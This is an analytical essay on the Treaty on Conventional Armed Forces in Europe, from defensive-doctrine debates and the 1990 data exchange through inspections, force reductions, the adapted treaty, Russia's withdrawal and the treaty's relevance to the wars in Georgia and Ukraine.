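A thin defence that depends on counterattacks needs the same mobile armoured forces as an invader. Starting from this problem, Conetta and Knight (1990) argued in *After Conventional Cuts* that parity alone would not make Europe stable. They were writing for the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, which had co-hosted the 1988 seminar in Moscow.

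They mainly criticised AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine since 1982, under which reserves would strike quickly at an invader's flanks and rear. Much of the force would wait well behind the border and might have to move 50 km or more east in a crisis. Soviet commanders could mistake that move for the start of an attack. If NATO's leaders delayed it to avoid alarming them, NATO's positions would be empty when the war began. Large concentrations of armour would also be tempting targets for a first strike. As Soviet troops went home, NATO's ability to advance across the border would grow by comparison, whatever its intentions.

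Conetta and Knight preferred a "spider and web" defence, which the German analyst Lutz Unterseher had helped to develop. Light infantry would cover the whole area and slow an invader down, while a smaller number of heavy mobile units moved within this web to block and counterattack. They argued that the force needed to hold a front depends as much on the army's design as on the front's length. Light troops could take over some of the ground covered by armoured divisions, so NATO could accept deeper cuts in heavy units.

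Davis and colleagues thought that most proposals for a purely defensive army relied too much on static troops and neglected counterattack. They suggested studying a mixture of infantry, obstacles and mobile heavy forces. Their objection is weaker against the spider and web, which keeps some armour, but they still disagreed with Conetta and Knight about how much to keep. Davis and colleagues wanted a large mobile reserve that could counterattack on a wide scale, while Conetta and Knight feared that the other side would see such a reserve as an invasion force.

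### Limits on readiness

A treaty can also restrict how quickly armies can use their weapons. In *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region* (1988), Davis called such limits "operational" arms control, as distinct from limits on the size and make-up of forces. He thought the two should go together.

Davis estimated that each side needed about 25 to 35 divisions in the central region for an initial defence, and treated anything above that as excess. Although the plan was meant to prevent surprise attack, he wanted both sides to keep the defensive minimum at high readiness, because NATO had fewer forces and needed them ready more than the Pact did. The restrictions would apply to the excess until the two sides got rid of it.

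His plan set three ceilings: one on forces already in place, one on those forces plus the units that could join them quickly, and one on the total. The parties would agree in advance that mobilising beyond the second ceiling counted as a provocation, even in a crisis, so governments would have less room to argue about what a build-up meant. He also proposed limits on ammunition and bridging equipment near the front.

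In the least obvious part of his plan, Davis wanted to restrict the training of small units, such as battalions, in the low-readiness reserves more than large exercises. An army can organise a large exercise fairly quickly if its battalions already know their work, but getting battalions to that level takes months. The 1989 RAND study suggested, purely as an illustration, that reservists outside the high-readiness units train no more than 30 days a year, seven of them in the field.

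The treaty adopted a little of this approach in its rules on storage and mobile bridges, but left out ammunition and reservist training. Davis admitted that checking readiness would be complicated and intrusive, but argued that preparing a low-readiness army to fight would take hundreds of thousands of people out of civilian jobs, which would be hard to hide. Inspectors would still have found it much easier to count tanks than to judge how well crews could use them.

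### Aircraft

Most of this work concentrated on ground forces, but Charles Kelley's 1993 study for RAND covered tactical aircraft. Lippert describes it as similar to Rohn's and as starting from the limits then proposed for the treaty.

The Congressional Budget Office compared the treaty's effects on land and in the air, scoring weapons by quality as well as number. Its memorandum follows Ambassador James Woolsey's speech in *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*. In 1988 the Pact led NATO by 1.5 to one on the ground in the central region and by 1.1 to one in the air. By early 1991, after unilateral Soviet cuts and the Pact's collapse, the Soviet Union alone was roughly level with NATO on the ground and slightly behind in the air. The treaty would then give NATO a lead of 1.7 to one on the ground and 1.3 to one in the air.

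By these figures, the treaty changed the ground balance much more than the air balance, which fits the high aircraft limit the Soviets had obtained. But the scores count forces before any fighting starts and include every reinforcement each side could bring in. They are a better guide to a long war than to a surprise air attack on NATO's airfields and depots, in which the attacker would try to destroy aircraft on the ground.

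### What numbers could settle

The treaty could meet the mandate's objectives on force size and disparities through numerical limits alone. It also did much to reduce the capability for large-scale offensive action. In Biddle and colleagues' model, equal ceilings cut the Pact's gains by 41 km, and the loss of its East European allies, a political change, cut them by another 28 km.

Even this depended on NATO maintaining its own forces, because a ceiling does not stop a state from falling far below it. If NATO had cut its forces to half its ceiling while the Soviet Union stayed at its own, the attacker would have gained 116 km, more than in 1988. If NATO had also kept its pre-treaty way of fighting, the model predicted a complete breakthrough.

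The capability for surprise attack depended much more on how armies trained and fought. Biddle and colleagues calculated that a Soviet force outnumbered by three to two could still break through if NATO spread its forward troops over less than 20 km and ordered them never to withdraw. Only a ceiling on Soviet tanks so low that the Soviet Union could not defend itself would fix that. Otherwise, NATO would have to hold back more reserves, teach its troops to give ground in good order and practise moving divisions from one national corps to another. Each of its 16 member states set its own doctrine, and the treaty did not require any of them to change it.

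## 1990 to 1995: declared data, inspections and destruction

Every limit in the treaty needed a starting count, so the 22 states exchanged data on their forces in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed. Each data book listed a country's units and their weapons. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, said the exchange had the "aura of a bazaar". Officials stacked their books on long rows of tables in the Hofburg Palace, then went round collecting everyone else's.

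The mood changed within days because the Soviet Union had declared far fewer weapons than other governments expected: 20,694 tanks, 29,348 armoured combat vehicles, 13,828 artillery pieces and 6,445 combat aircraft. According to a history of the American inspection agency published by the Federation of American Scientists, US officials told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks.

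The starting count mattered because it determined how much each state had to destroy. In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected its tank figure to 20,725. Its agreed maximum was 13,150, so it had to get rid of 7,575. Each tank left out of the declaration lowered that number by one. Additional views attached to the US Senate's report on the treaty, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, called the Soviet data false and asked the Senate not to let Moscow use the data to calculate its reductions.

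The American estimate was also wrong. Koulik and Kokoski report that it was made some time before the exchange, and that later intelligence led Washington to lower it, which narrowed the gap considerably. Soviet diplomats explained the rest of the gap by saying that the weapons had already left.

### Three routes out of the count

The Soviet Union had moved most of these weapons east of the Urals. A state had to reduce only what it held in the treaty area at signature, so anything moved out before 19 November 1990 did not have to be reduced. *The CFE Treaty* (Lowenthal 1992), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the Soviet figures for what was removed. The table also lists two smaller groups of weapons that stayed in Europe but that Moscow said did not count under the treaty.

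| Route | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the area before signature | about 21,000 | nearly 16,000 | 18,000–20,000 |
| Reassigned to naval infantry and coastal defence | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Classed as internal security, in the Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The move east was lawful, and the Soviets had not hidden it. Five weeks before the exchange, Shevardnadze wrote to Baker accounting for about 20,000 tanks. The army had destroyed, converted or exported 4,000, planned to destroy or convert another 8,000, and was sending the last 8,000 to the Soviet Far East to replace older ones. The United States had also moved weapons out, though far fewer, transferring 700 tanks to Egypt and selling 200 to Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states.

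Even so, the move greatly reduced the number of weapons the Soviet Union had to destroy or convert. By Lowenthal's figures, that number fell from 74,000 in January 1990 to 18,840. The negotiators had spent twenty months discussing a boundary and a list of weapons, which gave the Soviet army plenty of time to move listed weapons outside the boundary.

It is less clear whether this defeated the treaty's purpose. Tanks beyond the Urals are poorly placed for a surprise attack on Germany, and one American official called the move "an important step for stability". Koulik and Kokoski cite reports that the army had left many of the weapons in the open to rust and would need at least two years to restore them. But the tanks that went to divisions in Asia were still in use, and inspectors had no right to see them.

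The naval transfers involved far fewer weapons but caused much more trouble. The Soviet High Command had placed three army divisions under the navy as coastal defence forces, and also excluded four regiments of naval infantry. It argued that the mandate had left naval forces out of the talks. General Omelichev, a deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, said the transfers had begun in 1987 in response to Western superiority in amphibious forces. The other signatories, including the East Europeans, replied that Article III made no exception for land weapons under naval command.

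The 933 tanks made little difference to the military balance, but if Moscow was right, a government could take a tank division out of the treaty by changing which headquarters it reported to. NATO had refused to exempt interceptors for much the same reason.

The third route used a real exception for internal security forces. Moscow said this exception covered the troop carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service in charge of its land-based nuclear missiles. The Soviet data also omitted 18 light tanks belonging to civil defence units, without explanation.

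### The settlement of 1991

Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviets gave way on the naval units. In January 1991 the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, offered to seek no more exemptions if the West accepted this one, and Baker reportedly rejected the offer. The chief of the Soviet General Staff then offered to count the naval weapons if the army could keep more equipment on active duty. The Americans turned that down as well. Baker and Bessmertnykh finally agreed in Lisbon on 1 June, and all 22 states met to approve the terms on 14 June:

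- The naval units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to make equivalent cuts, on top of those it already owed.
- It would destroy or convert half of the extra tanks and artillery in Europe, under inspection. It could move the other half beyond the Urals if it destroyed the same number there, leaving evidence that satellites could see.
- From then on, every listed weapon based on land in the area would count, whatever force it belonged to, unless the treaty specifically exempted it.
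- The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 troop carriers outside the limits.

The Soviets made a separate political promise to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons they had moved east, about a quarter of the total, and not to store the rest in sets ready to equip new divisions.

The naval settlement added 3,738 weapons to the 19,689 that the Soviet Union already had to reduce, for a total of 23,427. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) rounds this to 23,000 and notes that officials had predicted 100,000 a year earlier.

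Inspections could not have settled this dispute, because both sides knew where the three divisions were and roughly what weapons they had. They disagreed only about whether those weapons counted toward the treaty's limits. The Joint Consultative Group could not impose an answer on Moscow. Moscow gave way because the United States would not ratify the treaty otherwise, and a government loses that leverage once it ratifies.

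### Sites and objects

The Soviet data also reduced the number of inspections. The treaty bases each state's inspection quota on its "objects of verification". An object is usually a regiment, brigade or separate battalion that holds weapons limited by the treaty, but it can also be a depot, repair unit, training establishment or airfield. A "declared site" is a location with one or more objects.

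The two alliances had argued until the last weeks of the negotiations about how to set inspection quotas. NATO wanted quotas based on a country's area and the number of weapons in it. Independent estimates suggested this would mean about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. The Soviets wanted quotas based on the number of military units. They often kept several units at one site, and they did not want a team visiting one regiment to inspect its neighbours as well.

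In October 1990 Washington decided to accept the Soviet unit of counting if Moscow accepted wider access. Hansen proposed this to Grinevsky at the State Department. Grinevsky sent for his verification specialist, Gennadiy Yefstaviyev, and the two negotiators wrote the last parts of the inspection rules alone in Hansen's room at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. Each inspection would cover one object, but the team could go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged only to another object. Negotiators called the shared ground "common areas". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the formula was ambiguous enough to cause problems later, and European governments resented the two superpowers settling it between themselves.

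Grinevsky had told other diplomats that month to expect 1,600 Soviet objects at signature and about 1,500 after the reductions. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that American officials had been planning on more than 1,900. The data books listed 895, which Moscow later corrected to 910. The table shows how the lower count affected the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept, assuming the number of objects then stayed the same.

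| Period | Quota, as a share of objects | With 1,500 objects | With 910 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 300 | 182 |
| Each of the next three years, during reductions | 10% | 150 | 91 |
| 120 days after reductions | 20% | 300 | 182 |
| Each year after that | 15% | 225 | 137 |

Soviet diplomats gave several reasons for the fall. The Soviet Union had emptied 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe, and had dropped another 80 sites because of the withdrawals. It also seemed to have removed every treaty-limited weapon from its chemical, communications and control units, which eliminated 360 objects. These changes account for 560, most of the difference.

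The 360 show a weakness in counting units. A chemical defence battalion with a few armoured vehicles counted as one object, the same as a regiment with a hundred tanks. By moving those few vehicles elsewhere, the Soviet army could remove an object without losing any real strength. NATO lost inspections, but it no longer had to spread the remaining ones over units that hardly mattered.

How much the lost inspections mattered depends on how a state might cheat. Koulik and Kokoski calculate the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of objects holding more weapons than they should and *n* is the number of objects inspectors pick at random. When 10 percent of objects are in violation, 40 inspections give a 99 percent chance, so the fall from 300 to 182 makes almost no difference. When only 1 percent are, the fall cuts the chance from 95 to 84 percent.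 But a state that hid a 10 percent surplus in 1 percent of its units would need to give each of them about ten times its normal equipment, which satellites would probably detect.

The formula assumes that the extra weapons are at declared objects. It says nothing about tanks in a forest or an unlisted warehouse.

### What inspectors could demand

The treaty also allows challenge inspections of undeclared places. A state can ask to inspect any area of up to 65 square kilometres without giving a reason. The host can refuse, but must then provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contains no weapons limited by the treaty. Challenge inspections count against the same quota, and could make up at most 15 percent of it until the reductions were complete and 23 percent afterwards.

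This was also the only way to inspect the naval units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that naval infantry weapons count towards the limits, but the units holding them are not objects of verification. The 1991 settlement therefore put the weapons back into the count without giving inspectors the right to see them on demand.

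States seldom used the challenge option. The United States led 16 challenge inspections between July 1992 and March 1996, compared with 116 inspections at declared sites, according to American records published by the Federation of American Scientists. The small number is consistent with good relations at the time, but it also means that the part of the system designed to find hidden weapons received little testing.

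The host could not refuse inspectors entry to a declared site. Inspectors could bring cameras and night-vision goggles, and the host had to provide a helicopter at a large site. But inspectors could not insist on entering a room whose only doors were two metres wide or less, since a tank would not fit through them.

The system worked better for states that cooperated. NATO countries shared their plans and results, and took guest inspectors from allied countries on most of their visits. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out no inspections before November 1995. NATO began to invite Eastern inspectors onto its teams, and in 1994 it opened its database of declarations and inspection reports to the Eastern states.

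### Destroying the surplus

The reduction period began in July 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and its successors had divided its obligations. Each state had to complete 25 percent of its reductions in every category within 16 months, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months, by 16 November 1995.

Crews could cut a tank apart, blow it up, crush it with a heavy weight or deform it. They could also convert some tanks into bulldozers, cranes or fire-fighting vehicles. Each state could convert 5.7 percent of its tanks or 150, whichever was more, up to a maximum of 750. The Soviet Union could convert 750, a tenth of the tanks it had to reduce. A few others could become museum pieces or targets on firing ranges. Aircraft could become classroom equipment.

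Foreign inspectors could watch any of this destruction as often as they liked, and the host could not refuse. They recorded each weapon's serial number or added their own mark, then checked it again when the work was finished, so that a state could not present the same tank twice. Checking destruction was simpler than checking that a country was under its ceiling, because inspectors did not have to know how many other tanks the country had. The United States led 142 of these inspections.

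Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, gives the results for the deadline of November 1995:

| Equipment | Number reduced |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 18,295 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,435 |
| Artillery | 9,349 |
| Combat aircraft | 2,096 |
| Attack helicopters | 249 |
| Total | 47,424 |

This was 95 percent of what the treaty required. Germany finished six months early, at a cost of more than 100 million marks. It had the second-largest task because it had inherited the East German army's weapons. The United States did not have to destroy anything. It planned to give its surplus, including 1,993 tanks, to Turkey, Greece, Spain and Portugal, which would scrap older weapons instead. The allies gained better tanks, so NATO's weapons fell more in number than in quality.

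Several Eastern states missed the deadline. Belarus stopped destroying weapons in February 1995 because it could not afford the work and preferred to sell its tanks. It started again in October after Germany promised help. Azerbaijan was well over its limits and Armenia slightly over. Inspectors could not check what either had lost or gained in the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia met its legal obligations only if the weapons of the Black Sea Fleet, which it was still dividing with Ukraine, did not count.

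The promise about weapons beyond the Urals, which was not legally binding, was the least well kept. Russia had fulfilled about a third of it by the end of 1995 and blamed the shortfall on cost. In May 1996 the other states gave Russia until 2000 to finish and agreed that, under certain conditions, leaving vehicles outdoors with their hoods up would count as destroying them.

The treaty caused only part of the fall in numbers. In November 1995, NATO countries had 57,194 weapons of the types limited by the treaty in Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and were allowed 78,800. The United States had 1,254 tanks there and was allowed 4,006. These governments were cutting their armies because the Cold War had ended, and most would have done so without a ceiling.

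### How much the counting proved

States carried out 2,351 inspections between July 1992 and November 1995. Wallner reports that most of the declared data proved accurate, with few serious difficulties outside the war zones of the Caucasus. The main exception was Russia's figures for its flank zone, which left out naval units, a paratroop regiment and equipment in districts that Russia hoped would be removed from the zone. Other governments could identify these omissions because they had location-by-location data to check the figures against. In the MBFR talks, by contrast, the two sides had argued for a decade about a single total.

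This evidence was good for detecting a large surplus but less reliable for a small one. Lowenthal wrote that no system could keep an exact tally of so many weapons, some of which were always being moved or repaired. Koulik and Kokoski cite a view among Western experts that a violation would become militarily significant at 20 to 30 percent over the limit, or about 2,600 to 3,900 extra Soviet tanks. Inspectors and satellites together had a good chance of finding a surplus that big. They might have missed a few hundred tanks, but that many would not have made an invasion possible.

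New production was a larger gap. The United States had wanted inspectors at factory gates, but its allies feared for their commercial secrets and the negotiators dropped the idea. They also decided against tagging, which would have put a hard-to-forge mark on every permitted weapon. With tags, an inspector who found one unmarked tank would have found a violation without needing to know the total number of tanks. Koulik and Kokoski think the number of weapons to be tagged was one obstacle. The lack of factory inspections was probably another, since a factory is the natural place to attach a tag.

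Some of the equipment that makes tanks useful in an attack was also hard for inspectors to detect. They would have had to look inside a tank to check for a stabilised gun, which lets the tank fire accurately while moving, and crews could bolt on extra armour after the inspectors had left. An army could move pontoon bridges in civilian trucks and store them in civilian warehouses.

Inspectors also learned things they could not count. Jonathan Dean expected their visits to reveal a good deal about readiness, training, morale and leadership, none of which the treaty limited. A team that found a reserve division training every week with full stocks of ammunition could warn its government, but it could not report a violation.

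## 1991 to 2026: how the limits broke down

When inspections began in July 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed, but the ceilings were the same. NATO's 16 members still shared one set. The other set now belonged to a group of countries with no common command, two of which were at war with each other. Zellner and Dunay (1998) call that group a "fictitious unity" in *When the Past Meets the Future*.

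### Tashkent: dividing the Soviet quota

Former Soviet forces limited by the treaty were stationed in eight of the new states. Some were also in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, but these countries regarded the Soviet army as an occupier and feared that joining the treaty would legitimize it. In October 1991 the parties agreed to leave the three out and count the weapons there against the Soviet ceilings. This solved the immediate problem but left three countries bordering Russia without treaty limits.

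The eight states had to divide the Soviet quota. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's representative argued in January 1992 that only Russia needed to ratify the treaty and that it would make the "necessary adjustments" with the others afterwards. The other governments refused, and Russia next asked for two-thirds of the ground weapons, which Ukraine rejected. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, each wanted more tanks. A committee made up mostly of senior officers worked out the shares, and the leaders signed the agreement in Tashkent on 15 May. The table shows some of the maximums in the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992).

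| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 11,480 | 6,415 | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 2,600 | 1,615 | 260 | 80 |
| Georgia | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| All eight states | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 | 1,500 |
| Russia's share | 49% | 57% | 49% | 67% | 59% |

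Russia got its two-thirds only in aircraft, though weapons it kept beyond the Urals still did not count.

The treaty also did nothing to balance members of the same group against each other. The sufficiency rule still capped any single state at 13,300 tanks, but this was now more than twice Russia's maximum, so it constrained no one. Russia could have 29 times as many tanks as Georgia. This gap hardly mattered in 1990, when the border that worried everyone ran between the two groups, but after 1992 the countries with most reason to fear Russia were in its own group.

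### Chechnya and the flank limit

Russia's share of the flank limit was 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured combat vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces. Some of these had to stay in storage, so active units in the far north and the Caucasus together could have only 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces. The negotiators had set the flank limit for a Soviet Union that bordered Turkey and Iran. Russia, whose southern border now ran through the Caucasus, began asking NATO to drop the limit in March 1993.

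NATO put Russia off until war in Chechnya forced it to respond. Russia sent its army into Chechnya, a breakaway republic in the North Caucasus, in December 1994 and had more than 40,000 soldiers and police there within a month. By the spring of 1995 Russian forces in the region were far over the limit. President Clinton raised the matter with President Yeltsin in Moscow in May, and later that month Turkey threatened to move troops to its north-eastern border.

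Russia was fighting a war on its own territory, and the treaty had no exemption for putting down a rebellion. Turkey's worry was just as reasonable, since tanks sent to fight in Chechnya could also threaten a neighbour.

When the reduction period ended in November 1995, Russia had largely met its overall ceilings, according to the Acronym Institute, but said it could not meet the flank limit. In May 1996 the parties, now 30, held their first review conference in Vienna. They made the flank zone smaller and allowed Russia to keep more weapons in the area the original zone had covered.

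| Russian limits in the original flank zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tashkent, 1992 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 | 4,360 |
| Until 31 May 1999 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 | 8,716 |
| After 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 | 7,900 |

The middle row shows what Russia already had there. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996) reported that the deal froze Russian holdings at their current level and gave Moscow three years to make small cuts, such as 97 tanks. About two-thirds of the permanent increase was in armoured combat vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Given 3 Years to Meet Limits on Arms* explained that the old limits still applied, but only to smaller regions.

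Russia had broken a limit, and the other parties had raised it to accommodate the breach. They had some reason to, since insisting on the old numbers might have lost them the whole treaty, and Russia was keeping to most of it. In the conference's final document, published by the Dutch government on Overheid.nl, the parties declared that the capability for surprise attack in Europe had "diminished substantially".

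Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova were less satisfied because they thought the document would let Russia station weapons on their territory without their consent. NATO governments replied that it did not allow this, and some told the four they had misunderstood it. But Russian troops were already in these countries, and whenever anyone raised this in the Joint Consultative Group, Russia answered that it was a bilateral matter. The four ratified at the last minute, in May 1997. Ukraine added a statement that nothing in the document amounted to consent to Russian weapons on its soil.

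### The adapted treaty

NATO's plan to admit former Warsaw Pact members caused a different problem, which a negotiator in Vienna called "political science fiction". If Poland joined NATO, its tanks would still count towards the other group's ceiling.

In the talks that opened in January 1997, Russia wanted a sufficiency rule for NATO as a whole, which would have made it hard for the alliance to keep adding members. It also wanted to lower every state's ceiling to its holdings in November 1995, which would have cut NATO's ceilings by 19 to 36 percent and Russia's by 5 to 14 percent. Finally, it wanted to ban foreign forces from anywhere they had not been present in November 1995. This would have kept NATO from stationing forces in Poland but allowed Russian troops to stay in Georgia and Ukraine.

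NATO proposed abolishing the groups and giving each country two limits. A *national ceiling* would cap the weapons a country owned anywhere in the treaty area. A *territorial ceiling* would cap all the ground weapons in a country, whoever owned them. An American tank in Poland would count towards both the American national ceiling and the Polish territorial ceiling.

The 30 states signed a treaty along these lines in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. Russia's national ceiling was 6,350 tanks and Germany's, the next largest, was 3,444. States could exceed their territorial ceilings for exercises and "temporary" deployments if they notified the others, but the treaty did not define "temporary". New states could join, which mattered to Moscow because of the Baltic countries.

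The new system protected small countries from a build-up of foreign forces on their own soil better than the old zones had, but it did much less to prevent a build-up in a neighbouring country. Outside the flanks, Russia could move its tanks freely around its European territory. Lippert points out that Russia could in theory stay within its limits and still mass far more forces than any of its western neighbours could match, because NATO had promised in 1997 not to station substantial combat forces permanently in its new member states.

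The adapted treaty never came into force. At Istanbul, Russia had also promised to withdraw all its troops from Moldova, reduce its forces in Georgia and set a timetable for closing its remaining bases there. NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia kept these promises. According to NTI, an American security think tank, the dispute by 2007 was over Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and a base at Gudauta in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Russia called the promises political and said NATO had invented the link to ratification. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified, and Ukraine never deposited the document needed for its ratification to count.

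The treaty rested on the rule that a state needs its host's consent to station troops abroad, and NATO would have made that rule look empty by ratifying while Russian soldiers stayed in Moldova against the Moldovan government's wishes. But by refusing to ratify over a few bases, NATO gave up a binding limit on Russia's whole army in Europe and a way to bring the Baltic states into the treaty. In 1991 the United States had withheld ratification to make Moscow count its naval infantry's tanks, and Moscow gave way within months. This time the Russians held out for almost eight years and then stopped taking part.

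### Suspension and withdrawal

In June 2007 Russia called an emergency conference, where it demanded quick ratification, Baltic membership in the treaty and lower ceilings for NATO to make up for the alliance's growth, but it did not get them. On 14 July it announced that it would suspend the treaty after 150 days, and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved by 418 votes to none. From 12 December Russia no longer sent data under the treaty or accepted inspections.

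The remaining steps took sixteen years:

- In November 2011 the United States, its NATO allies, Georgia and Moldova stopped carrying out certain obligations towards Russia, while continuing to apply the treaty among the other parties.
- In March 2015 Russia left the Joint Consultative Group, the last part of the system in which it still took part.
- On 10 May 2023 President Putin signed a decree to begin withdrawal, as Babel's *Russia withdraws from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reported.
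- In November 2023 the withdrawal took effect, and NATO's members announced that they would suspend the treaty as well.

Russia said that Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's application to join had finally prompted it to leave the treaty. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* notes that some NATO members said their own suspension could be reversed, but only if Russia returned to the treaty and ended its war in Ukraine.

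Russia's suspension of its participation in 2007 did the most damage. By 2023 NATO had gone nearly sixteen years without treaty inspections of Russian units, and Russia had fought three wars against countries that had signed the treaty.

### Three wars under the ceilings

Russia had stopped observing the treaty before it fought Georgia in 2008, took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, so these wars cannot show whether it would have kept to the treaty's limits. They do raise the question of whether obeying the limits would have prevented the attacks.

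The treaty's limits probably would not have prevented the 2008 war in Georgia. Georgia could have at most 220 tanks, so Russia needed 660 to outnumber them by three to one, the usual rule for an attacker. That was little more than a third of the 1,800 tanks Russia could keep in the original flank zone under the 1996 document, but nearly all of the 700 active tanks it could have on both flanks under the limit agreed at Tashkent. The Tashkent limit would at least have made a lawful build-up awkward, but the concession over Chechnya removed that difficulty. The war lasted from 7 to 15 August, too short for much reinforcement from elsewhere to matter.

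The ceilings had little bearing on the seizure of Crimea, because a limit on tanks does little to stop a partly covert operation. Russia already had troops there with Ukraine's agreement, because its Black Sea Fleet was based in Sevastopol. Soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula, and Russia then backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Lippert describes the opening of the conflict as hybrid warfare, a mixture of covert and regular military action.

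The 2022 invasion was the kind of large-scale offensive action that the mandate was meant to prevent. By December 2021, Russia had gathered close to 100,000 troops near Ukraine. In 1973, NATO had wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank army of 68,000 troops and 1,700 tanks from East Germany. With the same ratio of tanks to troops, the Russian force would have had about 2,500 tanks, or about 39 percent of Russia's ceiling under the adapted treaty. A force twice that size would still have been within the ceiling, provided Russia used tanks already west of the Urals.

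Russia began massing troops in March 2021, eleven months before it attacked, and the build-up was public knowledge, so a lack of warning was not the problem either. Inspectors could have reported which units had arrived and how well supplied they were, but they could not have used those counts to disprove Russia's denial that it meant to invade.

On paper, the ceilings gave Ukraine a fair chance against Russia, because they allowed Russia only 1.6 times as many tanks. The Warsaw Pact's ground forces had about the same lead over NATO's in 1988. But the ceilings didn't cover Russia's stocks beyond the Urals, which it could use to replace its losses.

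### Did the treaty fail?

Whether the CFE Treaty worked depends on whom it was supposed to protect. NATO and Russia have not fought each other. In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) scored 19 European arms control agreements from 0 to 1 for success and gave the CFE Treaty 0.4. He credited it with 15 effective years, up to Russia's suspension. In his thesis a year later, he counted at least 30 because the other states carried on without Russia. By his own guidelines, a treaty that worked for more than 20 years before its main rivals fell out should score 0.6.

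The treaty also seems to deserve little credit for the peace between NATO and Russia. As Lippert says, the danger it was written to address disappeared when the Warsaw Pact dissolved, before the limits took effect. The mandate's goal was to eliminate the capability for large-scale offensive action "in Europe", which includes Ukraine, so the treaty failed by that standard.

Lippert goes further, arguing that the collapse of conventional arms control was a main cause of the 2022 war. On his account, Russia spent thirty years trying to secure a military balance with NATO, mainly through treaties. The CFE Treaty gave it one, but the balance moved against Russia as NATO grew, and nothing replaced the original limits. NATO countries largely rejected a European security treaty that Moscow proposed in 2009. On 17 December 2021, Russia sent NATO and the United States draft agreements that would have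 required NATO to withdraw the forces it had placed in other European countries since 27 May 1997 and end all military activity in Ukraine. Western governments rejected the central demands in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

Lippert compares this explanation with other possible motives, including Putin's hold on power and the protection of Russian speakers in Ukraine. He calls the December drafts the only "smoking gun", because they dealt with military forces and contained almost nothing about Ukraine's internal affairs. He adds that no evidence conclusively rules out the other motives.

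This argument has two weaknesses. First, Lippert says it is uncertain whether Moscow meant the drafts seriously or expected a refusal that would justify the invasion. If Moscow wrote them to be refused, they reveal little about why it went to war. Second, his claim that Russia would not have invaded if NATO had signed an agreement that met Moscow's demands is hard to test. The claim would also be plausible whether the demands concerned tanks or anything else, since a government that gets what it demands rarely needs to fight for it.

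Other writers put the politics first. Wilcox, in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a dissertation on Russian policy towards the treaty, accepts that NATO's enlargement and its refusal to ratify were among Moscow's main complaints, but concludes that Russia abandoned the treaty because it wanted to dominate its neighbours, increasingly with its army. In Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft's *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Nadezhda Arbatova writes that the origins of the war are not directly related to the collapse of arms control. The European Leadership Network's *In Russia's perceived war with the West, arms control is collateral damage* describes Russia as using arms control talks to press Western governments over their support for Kyiv.

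The order of events supports Wilcox. Russia began asking to end the flank limit in March 1993, more than a year before Washington backed rapid NATO enlargement. The dispute that blocked the adapted treaty was about Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Enlargement made the quarrel worse, but Russia already wanted fewer limits on its forces in the south.

The politics explain Russia's withdrawal better than any flaw in the treaty does. The treaty's design still matters, because it would have left Georgia exposed even if Russia had stayed.

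Lippert also finds that agreements tend to last when states give real authority to an independent body. He scores the CFE Treaty zero on this, since its consultative group consisted of the states themselves. But the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, had more than 1,000 international monitoring staff, and Lippert gives them the top score for independent oversight and zero for success. A stronger body in Vienna might have settled arguments about definitions, but it probably could not have kept Russia in the treaty.

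### Missiles and drones

Missiles can now do much of what combat aircraft do at the start of a war, and the CFE Treaty never limited them. For three decades the INF Treaty's ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles filled part of the gap. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had developed a forbidden cruise missile. According to Lippert, Russia wanted one because a missile that keeps to the treaty's 500 km limit can barely reach past eastern Germany from Russian territory, while a longer-range one can hit most NATO capitals and the ports where American reinforcements would land. A ceiling of 3,450 aircraft is therefore no longer a good measure of how hard Russia could strike on the first day.

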